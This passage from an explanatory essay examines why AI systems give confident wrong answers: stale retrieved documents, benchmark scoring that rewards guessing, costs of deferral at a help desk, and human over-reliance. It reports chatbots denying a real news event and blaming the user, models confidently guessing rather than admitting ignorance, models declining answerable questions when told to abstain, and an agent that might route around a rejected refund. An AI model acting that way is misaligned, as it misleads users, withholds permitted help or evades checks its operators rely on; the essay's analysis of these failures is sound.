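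These measures can differ widely. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for its 2023 model GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the probabilities the model gave its answers closely matched how often they were correct, but reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers, made the match worse. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, another language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each reply sounded certain, but the variation suggests that no single date had a high probability.

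Asking several times can therefore expose a guess, but it works less well on an outdated fact. If a model gives the old refund policy a probability of 0.95, it will repeat that policy in all of three independent attempts 86% of the time. The token probabilities and stated confidence may both be high and the tone assured, but the customer could not tell from their agreement whether the policy is still in force.

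### A refund question after the policy has changed

Suppose a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 on 1 September. On 1 October a customer asks its chatbot whether she can return headphones she bought 20 days ago, and the right answer is no.

The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches an index of the shop's documents for passages related to the question and copies the best matches into the prompt. The language model then writes an answer from them. In principle this solves the problem of the training cutoff, because the shop can update its documents at any time.

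But the shop's staff published the new policy at a new address, and nobody removed the old page from the index. Both pages are about refunds, so both match the question. If the search returns only the old one, the chatbot tells the customer that she can return the headphones, and it may link to a genuine page on the shop's site.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often a search engine returns current and outdated documents. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, picked out sentences in which a fact had changed, and used language models to turn each change into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. This produced 96,124 questions, of which they used 10,000 for testing. Without weighting by date, their search engine put a current document among its top five results for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Giving recent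 documents more weight reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%.

The models often gave confident wrong answers when the search returned outdated passages but no current one, and more often gave no definite answer when it returned neither. For the refund question, a model may therefore be more likely to give a confident wrong answer if the search returns an old page than if it returns no page.

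If the search returns both pages, the model has to choose between them. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with three openly available models from 2024. The prompt included the current date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prefer the most current information. In both set-ups compared in the table, the model received a current passage and two similar but irrelevant ones. In one set-up, it also received an outdated passage. The remaining answers were neither right nor wrong, usually because the model expressed uncertainty.

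| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 4.3% | 80.8% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 4.9% | 68.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 4.1% | 53.7% | 19.9% |

Including one old passage more than tripled the share of wrong answers for every model. The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the effect differed between models. The larger Llama model was right on 88.0% of questions when the newest passage came first and on 74.4% when it came last. Qwen was right on 40.8% with the newest passage first and 61.7% with it last, so the best order for one model could make another less accurate.

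A model could also recognise old information and still answer wrongly. Ouyang and colleagues separately checked whether each model could identify the current passage as current and the outdated one as outdated. The larger Llama model answered wrongly 4% of the time when it identified both correctly, and 36% of the time when it identified only the outdated one.

These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages should not be applied to current products. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that their outdated passages were earlier versions of the same articles, so the old and new passages were more alike than most old and new web pages. That limits what the test shows about web search, but a shop's old and new refund pages would probably be just as similar.

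### When the model overrides the new page

Even if the search returns only the new page, the model may answer from what it learned in training. Suppose, as a simplification, that the prompt and the training each add to the raw scores of the two possible answers. The new page adds 4 to "14 days". If the model has seen little about refund periods, its training adds 1 to "30 days", and softmax gives "14 days" a probability of 0.95. If thousands of shops in the training text allowed 30 days, the training might add 6, and the probability of "14 days" would be only 0.12, even if the model had learned nothing about this particular shop.

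The experiment by Ouyang and colleagues puts a rough upper limit on how often a model overrides a current passage with an outdated answer learned in training. With a current passage and no outdated one, the larger Llama model gave wrong answers to 4.3% of questions, so it cannot have replaced the current answer with an old one more often than that. The limit may be too low for better-known facts, because many of the Wikipedia questions were obscure. The models seldom answered them well without a useful passage, which suggests that they had learned few answers that could override one.

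Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reports that in January 2026, Google's AI Overview, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all answered no when asked whether 2027 was next year. Claude began with the wrong answer even though its reply correctly gave the date as 15 January 2026, then corrected itself a few sentences later. ChatGPT also corrected itself, and Google's Gemini 3 model answered correctly. A likely explanation for the wrong answers is that "no" was correct throughout the period covered by the training text, although Futurism doesn't establish this.

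### Denying recent events

In the same month, the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Brian Barrett, executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about the capture after news organisations had reported it. Marcus quotes the replies in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. ChatGPT answered that the capture hadn't happened and that sensational headlines and misinformation had confused him. Perplexity, a service built around web search, answered that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and also suggested that Barrett had come across misinformation.

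Perplexity's wording turned an accurate statement about late 2025 into a denial of something that happened in 2026. Perplexity treated a lack of information as evidence that nothing had happened, as the intelligence briefers did in Rumsfeld's account.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues that these models are inevitably stuck at the time of their training, and that companies have people patch each failure as it comes to light. The first claim is true of a model without search, but the claim about patching is largely conjecture. Marcus found the ChatGPT error apparently fixed a couple of hours later, but the search system may simply have caught up with the news by then. Claude and Google's chatbot answered the question correctly from the start, so the outcome depended on the product and not only on the limits of language models.

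Smaller errors persist. In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date* put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All three knew who had won that summer's World Cup. Claude, with search switched on, named the iPhone 17 series as the newest, although Apple had already announced the iPhone 18 Pro, but it correctly described a feature of Apple's latest phone software. Five questions are too few to rank the chatbots, but they show that a chatbot can be up to date on one Apple product and behind on another, so a correct answer about recent news doesn't guarantee that the next answer will be correct.

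### Scoring that rewards guessing

If a model is unsure whether a policy is still in force, it could reply that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average and an abstention earns nothing, so guessing scores better whenever $p$ is above 0. Developers use these scores to choose and tune models, so they end up with models that guess when unsure.

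Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same flaw in four other benchmarks and notes that developers also use one of them, the school mathematics set GSM8K, to train models directly.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question and take away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The average score for answering is then

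$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above 0 only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. The help desk's threshold of 0.80 corresponds to a penalty of 4 points, which fits Gupta's costs: compared with human review, a correct routing saves 1 unit and a wrong one loses 4.

In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 short factual questions. Their simple safeguard had each model answer every question twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated how abstentions would count,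 the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had never answered.

That last result also supports an objection to the proposal. A penalty helps only if the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and these models answered too often even when told the penalty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that changing the scores leaves part of the problem to later training for honesty. It adds that the case against ordinary scoring is clearest for multiple-choice questions, where even a random guess earns points. In open questions, guessing improves the score only if the model has some useful information. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

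Instructing models to abstain can also make them decline questions they could answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) told older OpenAI models to abstain when they lacked evidence, and two of them declined 10% of the answerable questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead rewarded abstention during training. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

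The main difficulty with outdated facts is that the model may be confident in them. Suppose it gives the 30-day policy a probability of 0.95 and faces a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer. Its expected score for answering is 0.5 points, so it answers and loses 9. Only a penalty above 19 points would make it abstain, but it would then also withhold correct answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.95. The help desk had the same problem when it considered raising its threshold to 0.96.

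The theory behind the proposal doesn't cover this case well either. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, and they leave out errors that depend on context outside the prompt and the reply, which can include the date of the customer's question. They mention differences between training and use as another cause of error, but their argument about guessing concerns answers for which a model is somewhat uncertain.

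### Scores on tests that penalise wrong answers

Some tests already count a wrong answer as worse than none. In AA-Omniscience, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, a correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention counts as zero. The result is a net score between −100 and 100. The test also reports a hallucination rate, defined as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partly right answers} + \text{abstentions}}$$

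This rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so a rate of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of all its answers were wrong.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) report in *AA-Omniscience* that only three models scored above zero when the benchmark launched. GPT-5 tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. In spring 2026, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* gave hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

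By autumn, scores were much higher. In September, GPT-6 Astra led with a net score of 44 on the older AA-Omniscience questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. It ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

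Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in October, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of only 11%. The published scores are enough to work out roughly how each model reached its result.

| Model, October 2026 | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 |

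Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to about two-thirds of the rest. With the help desk's penalty of 4 points per wrong answer instead of 1, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 40 and Fable 5.1 about −20, assuming neither model changed its answers. Which model is better therefore depends on the penalty for an error.

A low hallucination rate can also come from answering very little. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, one of the smallest models in the ranking, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The test measures recall of facts in fields such as law and medicine, not whether a model detects that a fact has changed. A model can be good at declining questions it knows little about and still confidently give last year's refund policy after the policy has changed.

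### What search repairs and leaves

Search works best when the software looks up every question whose answer may have changed and finds a current page. All three chatbots probably got the World Cup question right this way. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit systems with search tools, because they can pass the questions they cannot answer to those tools.

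This works for gaps in a model's knowledge, but a model that searches only when its confidence is low will not search for the refund policy, on which its confidence is 0.95. A safer rule would be to search for every question about prices, policies, office-holders or product versions. The shop would have to decide in advance which subjects can change, and it could overlook some.

Search also does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to settle the question. Search can also return false information from the web. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. The models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles about the claims, so publishing a correction was not enough to fix the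 answers.

The Maduro and Full Fact cases call for opposite corrections. A chatbot that gave more weight to new reports would have accepted the capture sooner, but it would also accept more false claims. The shop can avoid much of this dilemma by limiting the search to its own documents and marking each policy page with the dates it applies. It still has to remove the old page or make sure the search software excludes it.

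### When an agent acts on an outdated fact

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as changing a record or making a payment. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) warns that tool calls and transactions can amplify a model's errors.

If the shop's chatbot only answers questions, it gives the customer with the headphones a wrong answer, which an employee may correct when she asks for her refund. An agent can carry out the whole process. It looks up the order, finds that 20 days have passed, compares that with the old 30-day limit, issues the refund and sends a confirmation. Each later step relies on the outdated limit without checking it, and the payment system receives an ordinary refund request that doesn't show where the limit came from.

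The agent may also write "eligible under the 30-day policy" in the customer's record. If the search index includes these records, search software that favours recent documents could rank this newer note above the policy page from 1 September. The next agent would then find recent support for the old rule.

An agent can also discover that a fact is outdated by acting on it. If the payment system enforces the 14-day limit, it rejects the refund, and the error message gives the agent information missing from the prompt. This protects the shop only if somebody has built the current rule into the payment system and the agent treats the rejection as evidence about the policy instead of looking for another way to make the payment.

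## Why a confident error costs more than an uncertain answer

The shop's agent issued a wrong refund because nothing in the process required a check. Checks cost money too, so an organisation needs a rule for when one is worthwhile. Researchers still start from the rule C. K. Chow published in 1970, which is that a person should review a case when the chance of an error, multiplied by the cost of that error, exceeds the cost of the review.

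### Chow's rule at the help desk

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that can decline to answer, use three costs: $C_c$ for a correct answer, $C_r$ for a review and $C_e$ for an error. A review costs more than a correct answer and less than an error. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, acting on it costs $pC_c + (1-p)C_e$ on average. This is no more than the cost of a review when

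$$p \geq \frac{C_e - C_r}{C_e - C_c}$$

Suppose a correct routing at the help desk costs nothing, a review costs 5 units and a misrouting costs 25. The threshold is then 20/25, or 0.80. This is the same threshold as in Gupta's illustration, because both costs are five times as large.

The rule uses only which side of the threshold a case is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A wrong score therefore does harm only when it puts a case on the wrong side, as happened with the sign-in tickets.

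| Sign-in tickets, cost per day | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic routing, as the scores predict | 2 × 25 = 50 | 2.75 × 25 = 69 |
| Automatic routing, actual | 2 × 25 = 50 | 17 × 25 = 425 |
| Review of every ticket | 40 × 5 = 200 | 55 × 5 = 275 |

After the launch, sending the tickets through without review costs the desk 425 units a day, while reviewing them costs 275, so the desk should review them. But at a score of 0.95, the rule in effect puts the cost of sending them through at 69 units. It therefore sends them through, which costs the desk 150 units a day more than review would.

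Chow's rule assumes that the scores are the true probabilities. Hendrickx and colleagues advise against it when the scores are only estimates, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were badly wrong. An alternative is to pick the threshold using the model's measured error rate at each possible setting. That avoids treating scores as probabilities, but if the desk measured those error rates before the launch, it would still choose the wrong threshold for sign-in tickets.

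### Too much confidence and too little

Let $q$ be the real chance that the router's answer is right. If the score is wrongly above the threshold, the desk loses $25(0.80-q)$ per ticket by not reviewing it, and if the score is wrongly below, the desk loses $25(q-0.80)$ by reviewing it.

The first loss can reach 20 units, when the router is always wrong. The second can't exceed 5 units, the loss from an unnecessary review. At this threshold, the largest loss from overconfidence is therefore four times the largest loss from underconfidence. The sign-in tickets are a mild case, with a loss of about 2.7 units per ticket when $q$ is 0.69.

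For a threshold $t$, the worst-case loss from excess confidence is $t/(1-t)$ times the worst-case loss from needless caution, so the ratio depends on the costs that set $t$. If a review cost 15 units instead of 5, the threshold would be 0.40 and needless caution could cost more than excess confidence.

A confident error also doesn't always show that the desk made a bad decision. Before the launch, the desk could have prevented the 2 daily errors on sign-in tickets by reviewing all 40 tickets, but this would have cost 100 units per error prevented, four times the cost of an error. After the launch, the same review costs about 16 units per error prevented, so it is worthwhile.

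### Reviewers who make mistakes

These figures are correct only if a reviewer always picks the right team. Mandal and colleagues found that human dispatchers did so about 85% of the time. If reviewers are right with probability $r$, a reviewed ticket costs $5 + 25(1-r)$ on average, and the threshold falls to $r - 0.20$, or 0.65 for reviewers who are right 85% of the time.

Sign-in tickets, at 69%, are above that. Reviewing all 55 would cost 275 units for the work and about 206 for the reviewers' own mistakes. The total of 481 is more than the 425 for automatic routing, so automatic routing would cost less, although only by luck. Review would cost less only if the reviewers were right on more than 49 of the 55 tickets, or 89%.

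But their average accuracy may not apply here. A reviewer who sees only the text has no more information than the router, because all 55 tickets read the same. If that reviewer sends every ticket to Network, the desk pays for the reviews and still has 17 errors, which comes to 700 units. A review helps only if the reviewer can get information the router doesn't have, for instance by asking the employee which sign-in service failed.

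Asking the employee a question takes time, so these reviews may cost more than others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a review cost $c(x)$ that varies from case to case. With the cost of an error set to 1, the rule defers a case when the highest probability is no more than $1 - c(x)$. If the question raises the cost of a review from 5 units to 8, $c(x)$ is 8/25 and the threshold for sign-in tickets is 0.68. With a highest probability of 0.69, these tickets would just qualify for automatic routing.

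But Chow's rule considers each ticket separately, and the desk can also learn from a review about later tickets. A reviewer who asked about 10 of the 55 sign-in tickets, chosen at random, would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that belonged to Identity. The 10 reviews would cost 80 units and could reveal a problem that costs hundreds of units a day. The rule therefore undervalues review when the world may have changed.

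### Time to discovery

A person sees a deferred ticket before anything happens to it. A misrouting at high confidence repeats every day until somebody notices the pattern. The loss is roughly

$$\text{loss} = \text{errors per day} \times \text{cost per error} \times \text{days until discovery}$$

The 15 new errors each day cost 375 units, so the desk loses 375 if it discovers them on the first day and 7,500 if it takes 20 working days. Discovery alone doesn't stop the errors, so the count of days should run until somebody changes the model or the routing rule.

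The formula also assumes a steady rate. Suppose the company moves its staff to the new service gradually, with one Identity ticket on the first day, two on the second and so on. After 15 days the desk has misrouted 120 tickets, for a loss of 3,000 units. After 30 days it has misrouted 465, for a loss of 11,625 units, so doubling the delay has almost quadrupled the loss.

Common errors tend to come to light sooner than rare ones. Suppose technicians report 2% of the misrouted Identity tickets they receive, and the desk's manager investigates after the third report. At 15 errors a day, the third report arrives after 10 days on average, by which time the desk has lost 3,750 units. With one error a day it takes 150 days, and the loss is again 3,750. The rate of errors cancels out:

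$$\text{expected loss} = \frac{\text{cost per error} \times \text{reports needed}}{\text{share of errors reported}} = \frac{25 \times 3}{0.02} = 3{,}750$$

If technicians reported 4% of these tickets, the loss would be half as large. The loss from a rare blind spot is probably larger than calculated, because a manager may not connect three complaints that arrive months apart.

### Similar cases that fail together

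Lakkaraju and colleagues give a reason to expect confident errors to occur in groups. If a model gives two cases with similar features the same answer with similar confidence, it probably used similar logic for both. If one answer is a confident error, the other is likely to be one too, though they add that this doesn't always hold.

Grouping errors doesn't change the average loss if each error causes the same loss. But the loss per error can rise with the number of errors. Suppose the Network team can pass on up to 10 misrouted sign-in tickets a day without neglecting other work, and each one beyond that causes a loss of 50 units instead of 25. The 17 errors then cause a loss of 600 units a day, not 425. If 40 sign-in tickets each had an independent 5% chance of being misrouted, as before the launch, the team would practically never receive more than 10 misrouted tickets in a day.

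A second check also helps less when it has the same blind spots as the first. Two independent checks that each miss 5% of errors will both miss only 0.25%. If both learned from the same set of old tickets and miss the same errors, the second catches nothing that the first missed.

All 15 extra errors also fall on employees who use the new service, rather than on a random sample of employees. But errors of one kind are easier to fix once found, since one new routing rule can deal with all the sign-in tickets, whereas 15 unrelated mistakes might need 15 separate corrections.

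### Later steps and later training data

As with the shop's refund agent, later steps may act on a wrong answer without checking it. After the router picks Network, a script might test the employee's connection, find nothing wrong and close the ticket as solved.

A chain of accurate steps can still produce a doubtful result. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only 77% of the time. The chain would fall below the desk's 0.80 threshold even though each step clears it. If the first step is right only 69% of the time, the chain's accuracy drops to 56%.

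Undoing the later steps also adds to the cost of a misrouting. If each of the four steps after the routing adds 10 units, the total is 65 units, and Chow's rule gives a threshold of 60/65, or 0.92. A desk that automates more of its work after routing should therefore set a higher confidence threshold for the router, even if the router hasn't changed.

Wrong answers can also become training data when Network staff close Identity tickets themselves. If they do this with 6 of the 15 each day, the records will list 44 of the 55 tickets as Network. A router retrained on these records would assign Network a confidence of exactly 0.80, which meets the threshold, so all 55 tickets would again skip review.

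A calibration check on the same records would find nothing wrong, because 80% of the tickets carry the Network label. The check would count 11 errors a day instead of 17. Retraining was meant to end the loss, but here it delays discovery of the problem. If the tickets had gone to a reviewer who asked about the cause, their labels would not have depended on the router's answer.

Zhang and colleagues mention a similar case, in which people label a new aircraft type's signals as older types until the detector performs so badly that an officer suspects a new type exists. Missing information caused those wrong labels, whereas the wrong labels at the help desk come partly from the model's own routing.

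### How people respond to confident answers

In many workplaces an AI system only advises and a person makes the decision. That person could catch an error before it takes effect, but experiments suggest that people are less likely to do so when the answer is worded confidently.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that opened with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that opened with "I am certain it's".

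*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) extended this to bilingual speakers, with 45 participants each for French, German and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and the beginning of a model's answer in English or their other language, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. In a separate test on exam questions, the researchers measured how often a model's strongly worded answers were wrong. They multiplied this error rate by the reliance rate to estimate the risk that a person relies on a wrong answer. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

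| Language | People rely on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that are wrong | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

The product is only a rough guide because it combines two sets of questions and assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. A router's bare "Network" expresses no degree of certainty, and according to Rathi and colleagues, people rely on such plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones.

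Hedging can help people answer more accurately. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, participants agreed with the system less and gave more accurate answers themselves when its answers opened with those words. But the form of the hedge matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no sign of uncertainty, while others saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of reasoning or for each word.

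Scores for each word made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them check fewer outside sources, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy, which Villavicencio and colleagues suggest may be due to the difficulty of the questions. They also deliberately kept scores that were too high for wrong answers, because current methods often produce them, so the study is a fair test of current displays but not of well-calibrated ones.

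A system's confidence also makes its users more confident. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI system's certainty was high. The difference was clear but small, between about 0.2 and 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

The changes were much larger when people who would otherwise have had no help gained access to an AI system. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people in total. The questions were about minor visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives, because the model used in the experiments almost always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

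In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI declined to answer 17% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 1%. Average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. In the experiments that recorded correct answers, 27.5% of unpaid participants' answers were right without AI and 9.2% with it. With access to AI, people who would otherwise have recognised a gap in their knowledge confidently gave wrong answers.

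Paying people for accuracy helped only partly. In one experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question. This raised the share of questions that participants with AI declined from 2% to 8%, but participants without AI declined 41% under the same rule. The experiments compare AI advice with no advice, so they cannot show how much of the effect came from confident wording. It's also unclear whether people would behave the same way with a system that is usually right.

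In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave describe three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on reasoning puzzles. The researchers secretly controlled whether an optional AI assistant answered correctly. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the first experiment, people without the assistant solved about 46% of the puzzles, while people with access to it solved 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. Wharton Executive Education (2026) adds that people's confidence rose even though the assistant was wrong on roughly half the puzzles.

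These results support using the assistant as well as heeding the warning. A right answer raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 15, so access would improve accuracy on average if the assistant were right more than 37.5% of the time, provided the two effects stayed the same. This calculation gives all mistakes equal weight, which Chow's rule does not.

### The case for deferring less

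Each unnoticed misrouting costs five times as much as a review. After the launch, the desk's 100 deferred tickets cost 500 units a day and its 42 misroutings cost 1,050, a total of 1,550. Reviewing all 1,015 tickets would cost 5,075, more than three times as much. The desk therefore has reason to defer the sign-in tickets, but not to review every confident answer.

Reviewers are also limited in number. If they can handle 120 tickets a day, adding the 55 sign-in tickets to the usual 100 leaves 35 unreviewed each day, and the queue grows. Reviewing a sign-in ticket saves 2.7 units on average, while reviewing a ticket with a 50% chance of being right saves 7.5. If there isn't time for both, the sign-in ticket should go through automatically, even though reviewing it would be worthwhile if there were enough reviewers.

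Reviewing more tickets can make the reviews worse because of alarm fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after many have turned out to be false. If the desk had reviewed every sign-in ticket before the launch, 38 of 40 would have needed no correction, so a reviewer who got into the habit of confirming the router's choice would have been right 95% of the time. After the launch, the same habit would let all 17 errors through, and the cost would again be 700 units, more than with no review at all.

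Reviewers have to correct more than 11 of the 17 errors, without adding any of their own, to be worth their cost. If they accepted wrong answers as often as the people who consulted Shaw and Nave's assistant, they would correct only three or four. This comparison is only an illustration, because Shaw and Nave studied volunteers solving puzzles, not trained dispatchers. Accountability may help. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on automated aids when they had to answer for their own accuracy.

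Users may also abandon a system that gives uncertain answers too often. If the desk's staff stopped using the router and sorted every ticket by hand, they would spend 3,525 units a day more than they do now. That is more than 23 times what the sign-in errors add each day beyond the cost of review. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes 2022 research in which overstating a model's confidence improved the accuracy of people's final decisions, which can happen when people are too reluctant to take good advice.

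Overstating confidence is a risky remedy, however, because it also makes users more likely to accept wrong answers, which can become more common when the world changes. Errors can also drive users away, just as hesitation can. Starbucks dropped its counting app after months of complaints about miscounts.

### When the confident error is cheaper

The costs determine when automatic routing remains the better choice for the sign-in tickets. Each row of the table changes one figure and keeps the others the same.

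| Figure | In the example | Automatic routing is cheaper if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a misrouting | 25 | below 16.2 |
| Cost of a review | 5 | above 7.7 |
| Accuracy of reviewers | 100% | below 89% |
| Identity tickets per day | 15 | 7 or fewer |

The first row covers errors that are quick to reverse. If Network staff recognise an Identity ticket at a glance and forward it with one click, a misrouting might cost 6 units. The 17 errors would then cost 102 units a day, and reviewing all 55 tickets to prevent them would be wasteful. Other errors, such as a payment to a fraudster, cannot be reversed, and their cost doesn't depend on how soon anyone notices.

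Fast feedback can also teach people to discount an overconfident system. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged over 50 rounds whether an AI system's answer was right, seeing only its confidence score. The system was right half the time. One group saw scores that were systematically too high. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the share of that group's judgements that were correct rose from 55% to 87%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%.

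Participants in the experiment could learn to demand a higher score because they were told the truth immediately after each judgement, and because the system's wrong answers still had lower scores on average than its right ones. At the help desk, staff may not learn for days whether a confidently routed ticket went to the right place. An Identity ticket also has the same score as a correctly routed Network ticket, so staff who learned to distrust a score of 0.95 would have to distrust both.

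## Routing errors, backlogs and escalations

The help desk's cost of 25 units per misrouting is invented. Real systems allow a better estimate because their software logs each team that receives a case and how long the case stays there. Engineers use the term "triage" for ranking and assigning incoming problems. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 234 papers, uses "bug tossing" for passing a report from team to team until someone can resolve it.

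A model's confident error can start a series of transfers like this, but so can a vague complaint, a hard-to-diagnose fault or a tired dispatcher. The logs record delays well, but they seldom show whether a model was overconfident.

### Nine months of incidents at Microsoft Azure

The most detailed account comes from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform. *Scouts* (Gao, Yaseen and colleagues, 2020) studied nine months of logs on incidents that involved PhyNet, the team responsible for every switch and router in the data centres. An incident is any unintended behaviour that could make a service slower or unavailable. Customers, engineers and automatic monitors all report incidents.

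Most routing at the time relied on people and fixed rules. Monitors used built-in rules to route the problems they detected. Support staff routed customers' reports using written procedures, past experience and a text classifier that suggested teams and rated its confidence as high, medium or low.

PhyNet was often one of the first suspects. On the median day, 35% of the incidents it worked on had a cause outside PhyNet. Of the incidents that passed through PhyNet, 58% either went to other teams before PhyNet resolved them or moved on from PhyNet to another team. An average of 1.6 teams investigated each incident that PhyNet resolved, and the maximum was 11.

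Misrouted incidents took 10 times as long to resolve, on average, as those sent straight to the right team. Gao and colleagues warn that the misrouted incidents are probably a biased sample, since an incident may be misrouted because it is hard to diagnose. The bias seems large. If misrouting alone explained the tenfold difference, sending a typical misrouted incident straight to PhyNet would have saved about nine-tenths of the time, but they report that it would have saved more than half the time for only 20% of misrouted incidents. A few very long incidents may also have raised the average.

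The estimated savings from perfect routing are a better measure of the time lost to misrouting. Perfect routing would have cut the time to mitigation (the time until engineers stop the harm) by 32% for low-severity incidents and 47.4% for medium-severity ones, but by only 0.15% for high-severity ones, because all teams join in on the most serious incidents anyway. Across all teams, better routing could have saved an average of 97.6 hours of investigation a day, roughly the working day of 12 people, and more than 302 hours on about one day in ten. These estimates are calculated from the logs, and nobody tested them in a trial.

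The researchers examined 200 rerouted incidents in depth. In 122 of them, at least one team joined the investigation unnecessarily. The affected system depended on that team's equipment, so it was reasonable to suspect a fault there. In 28, the customer had misconfigured something or overloaded a virtual machine, and engineers spent time ruling out Azure's own equipment.

Upgrades caused 52 of the 200 incidents. These changes differ from the one at the help desk, where a new team took over some sign-in tickets. When an upgrade breaks a switch, the fault is new, but PhyNet is still responsible for the switch.

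A recent change can also mislead people. When connections to one network address began to fail, support staff sent the incident to the load-balancing team because it had just updated its software in the same cluster of servers. That team found nothing wrong, and neither did the next. PhyNet, the third team to receive the incident, quickly found a switch that had reloaded and triggered a known bug.

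All these delays arose when people and rule-based systems did most of the routing, so they indicate how much harm misrouting causes, but not how much a model's overconfidence causes.

### A model that guards one team's queue

Gao and colleagues built a Scout to automate part of this work. A Scout is a model that predicts whether one particular team is responsible for an incident, and it provides a confidence score and an explanation.

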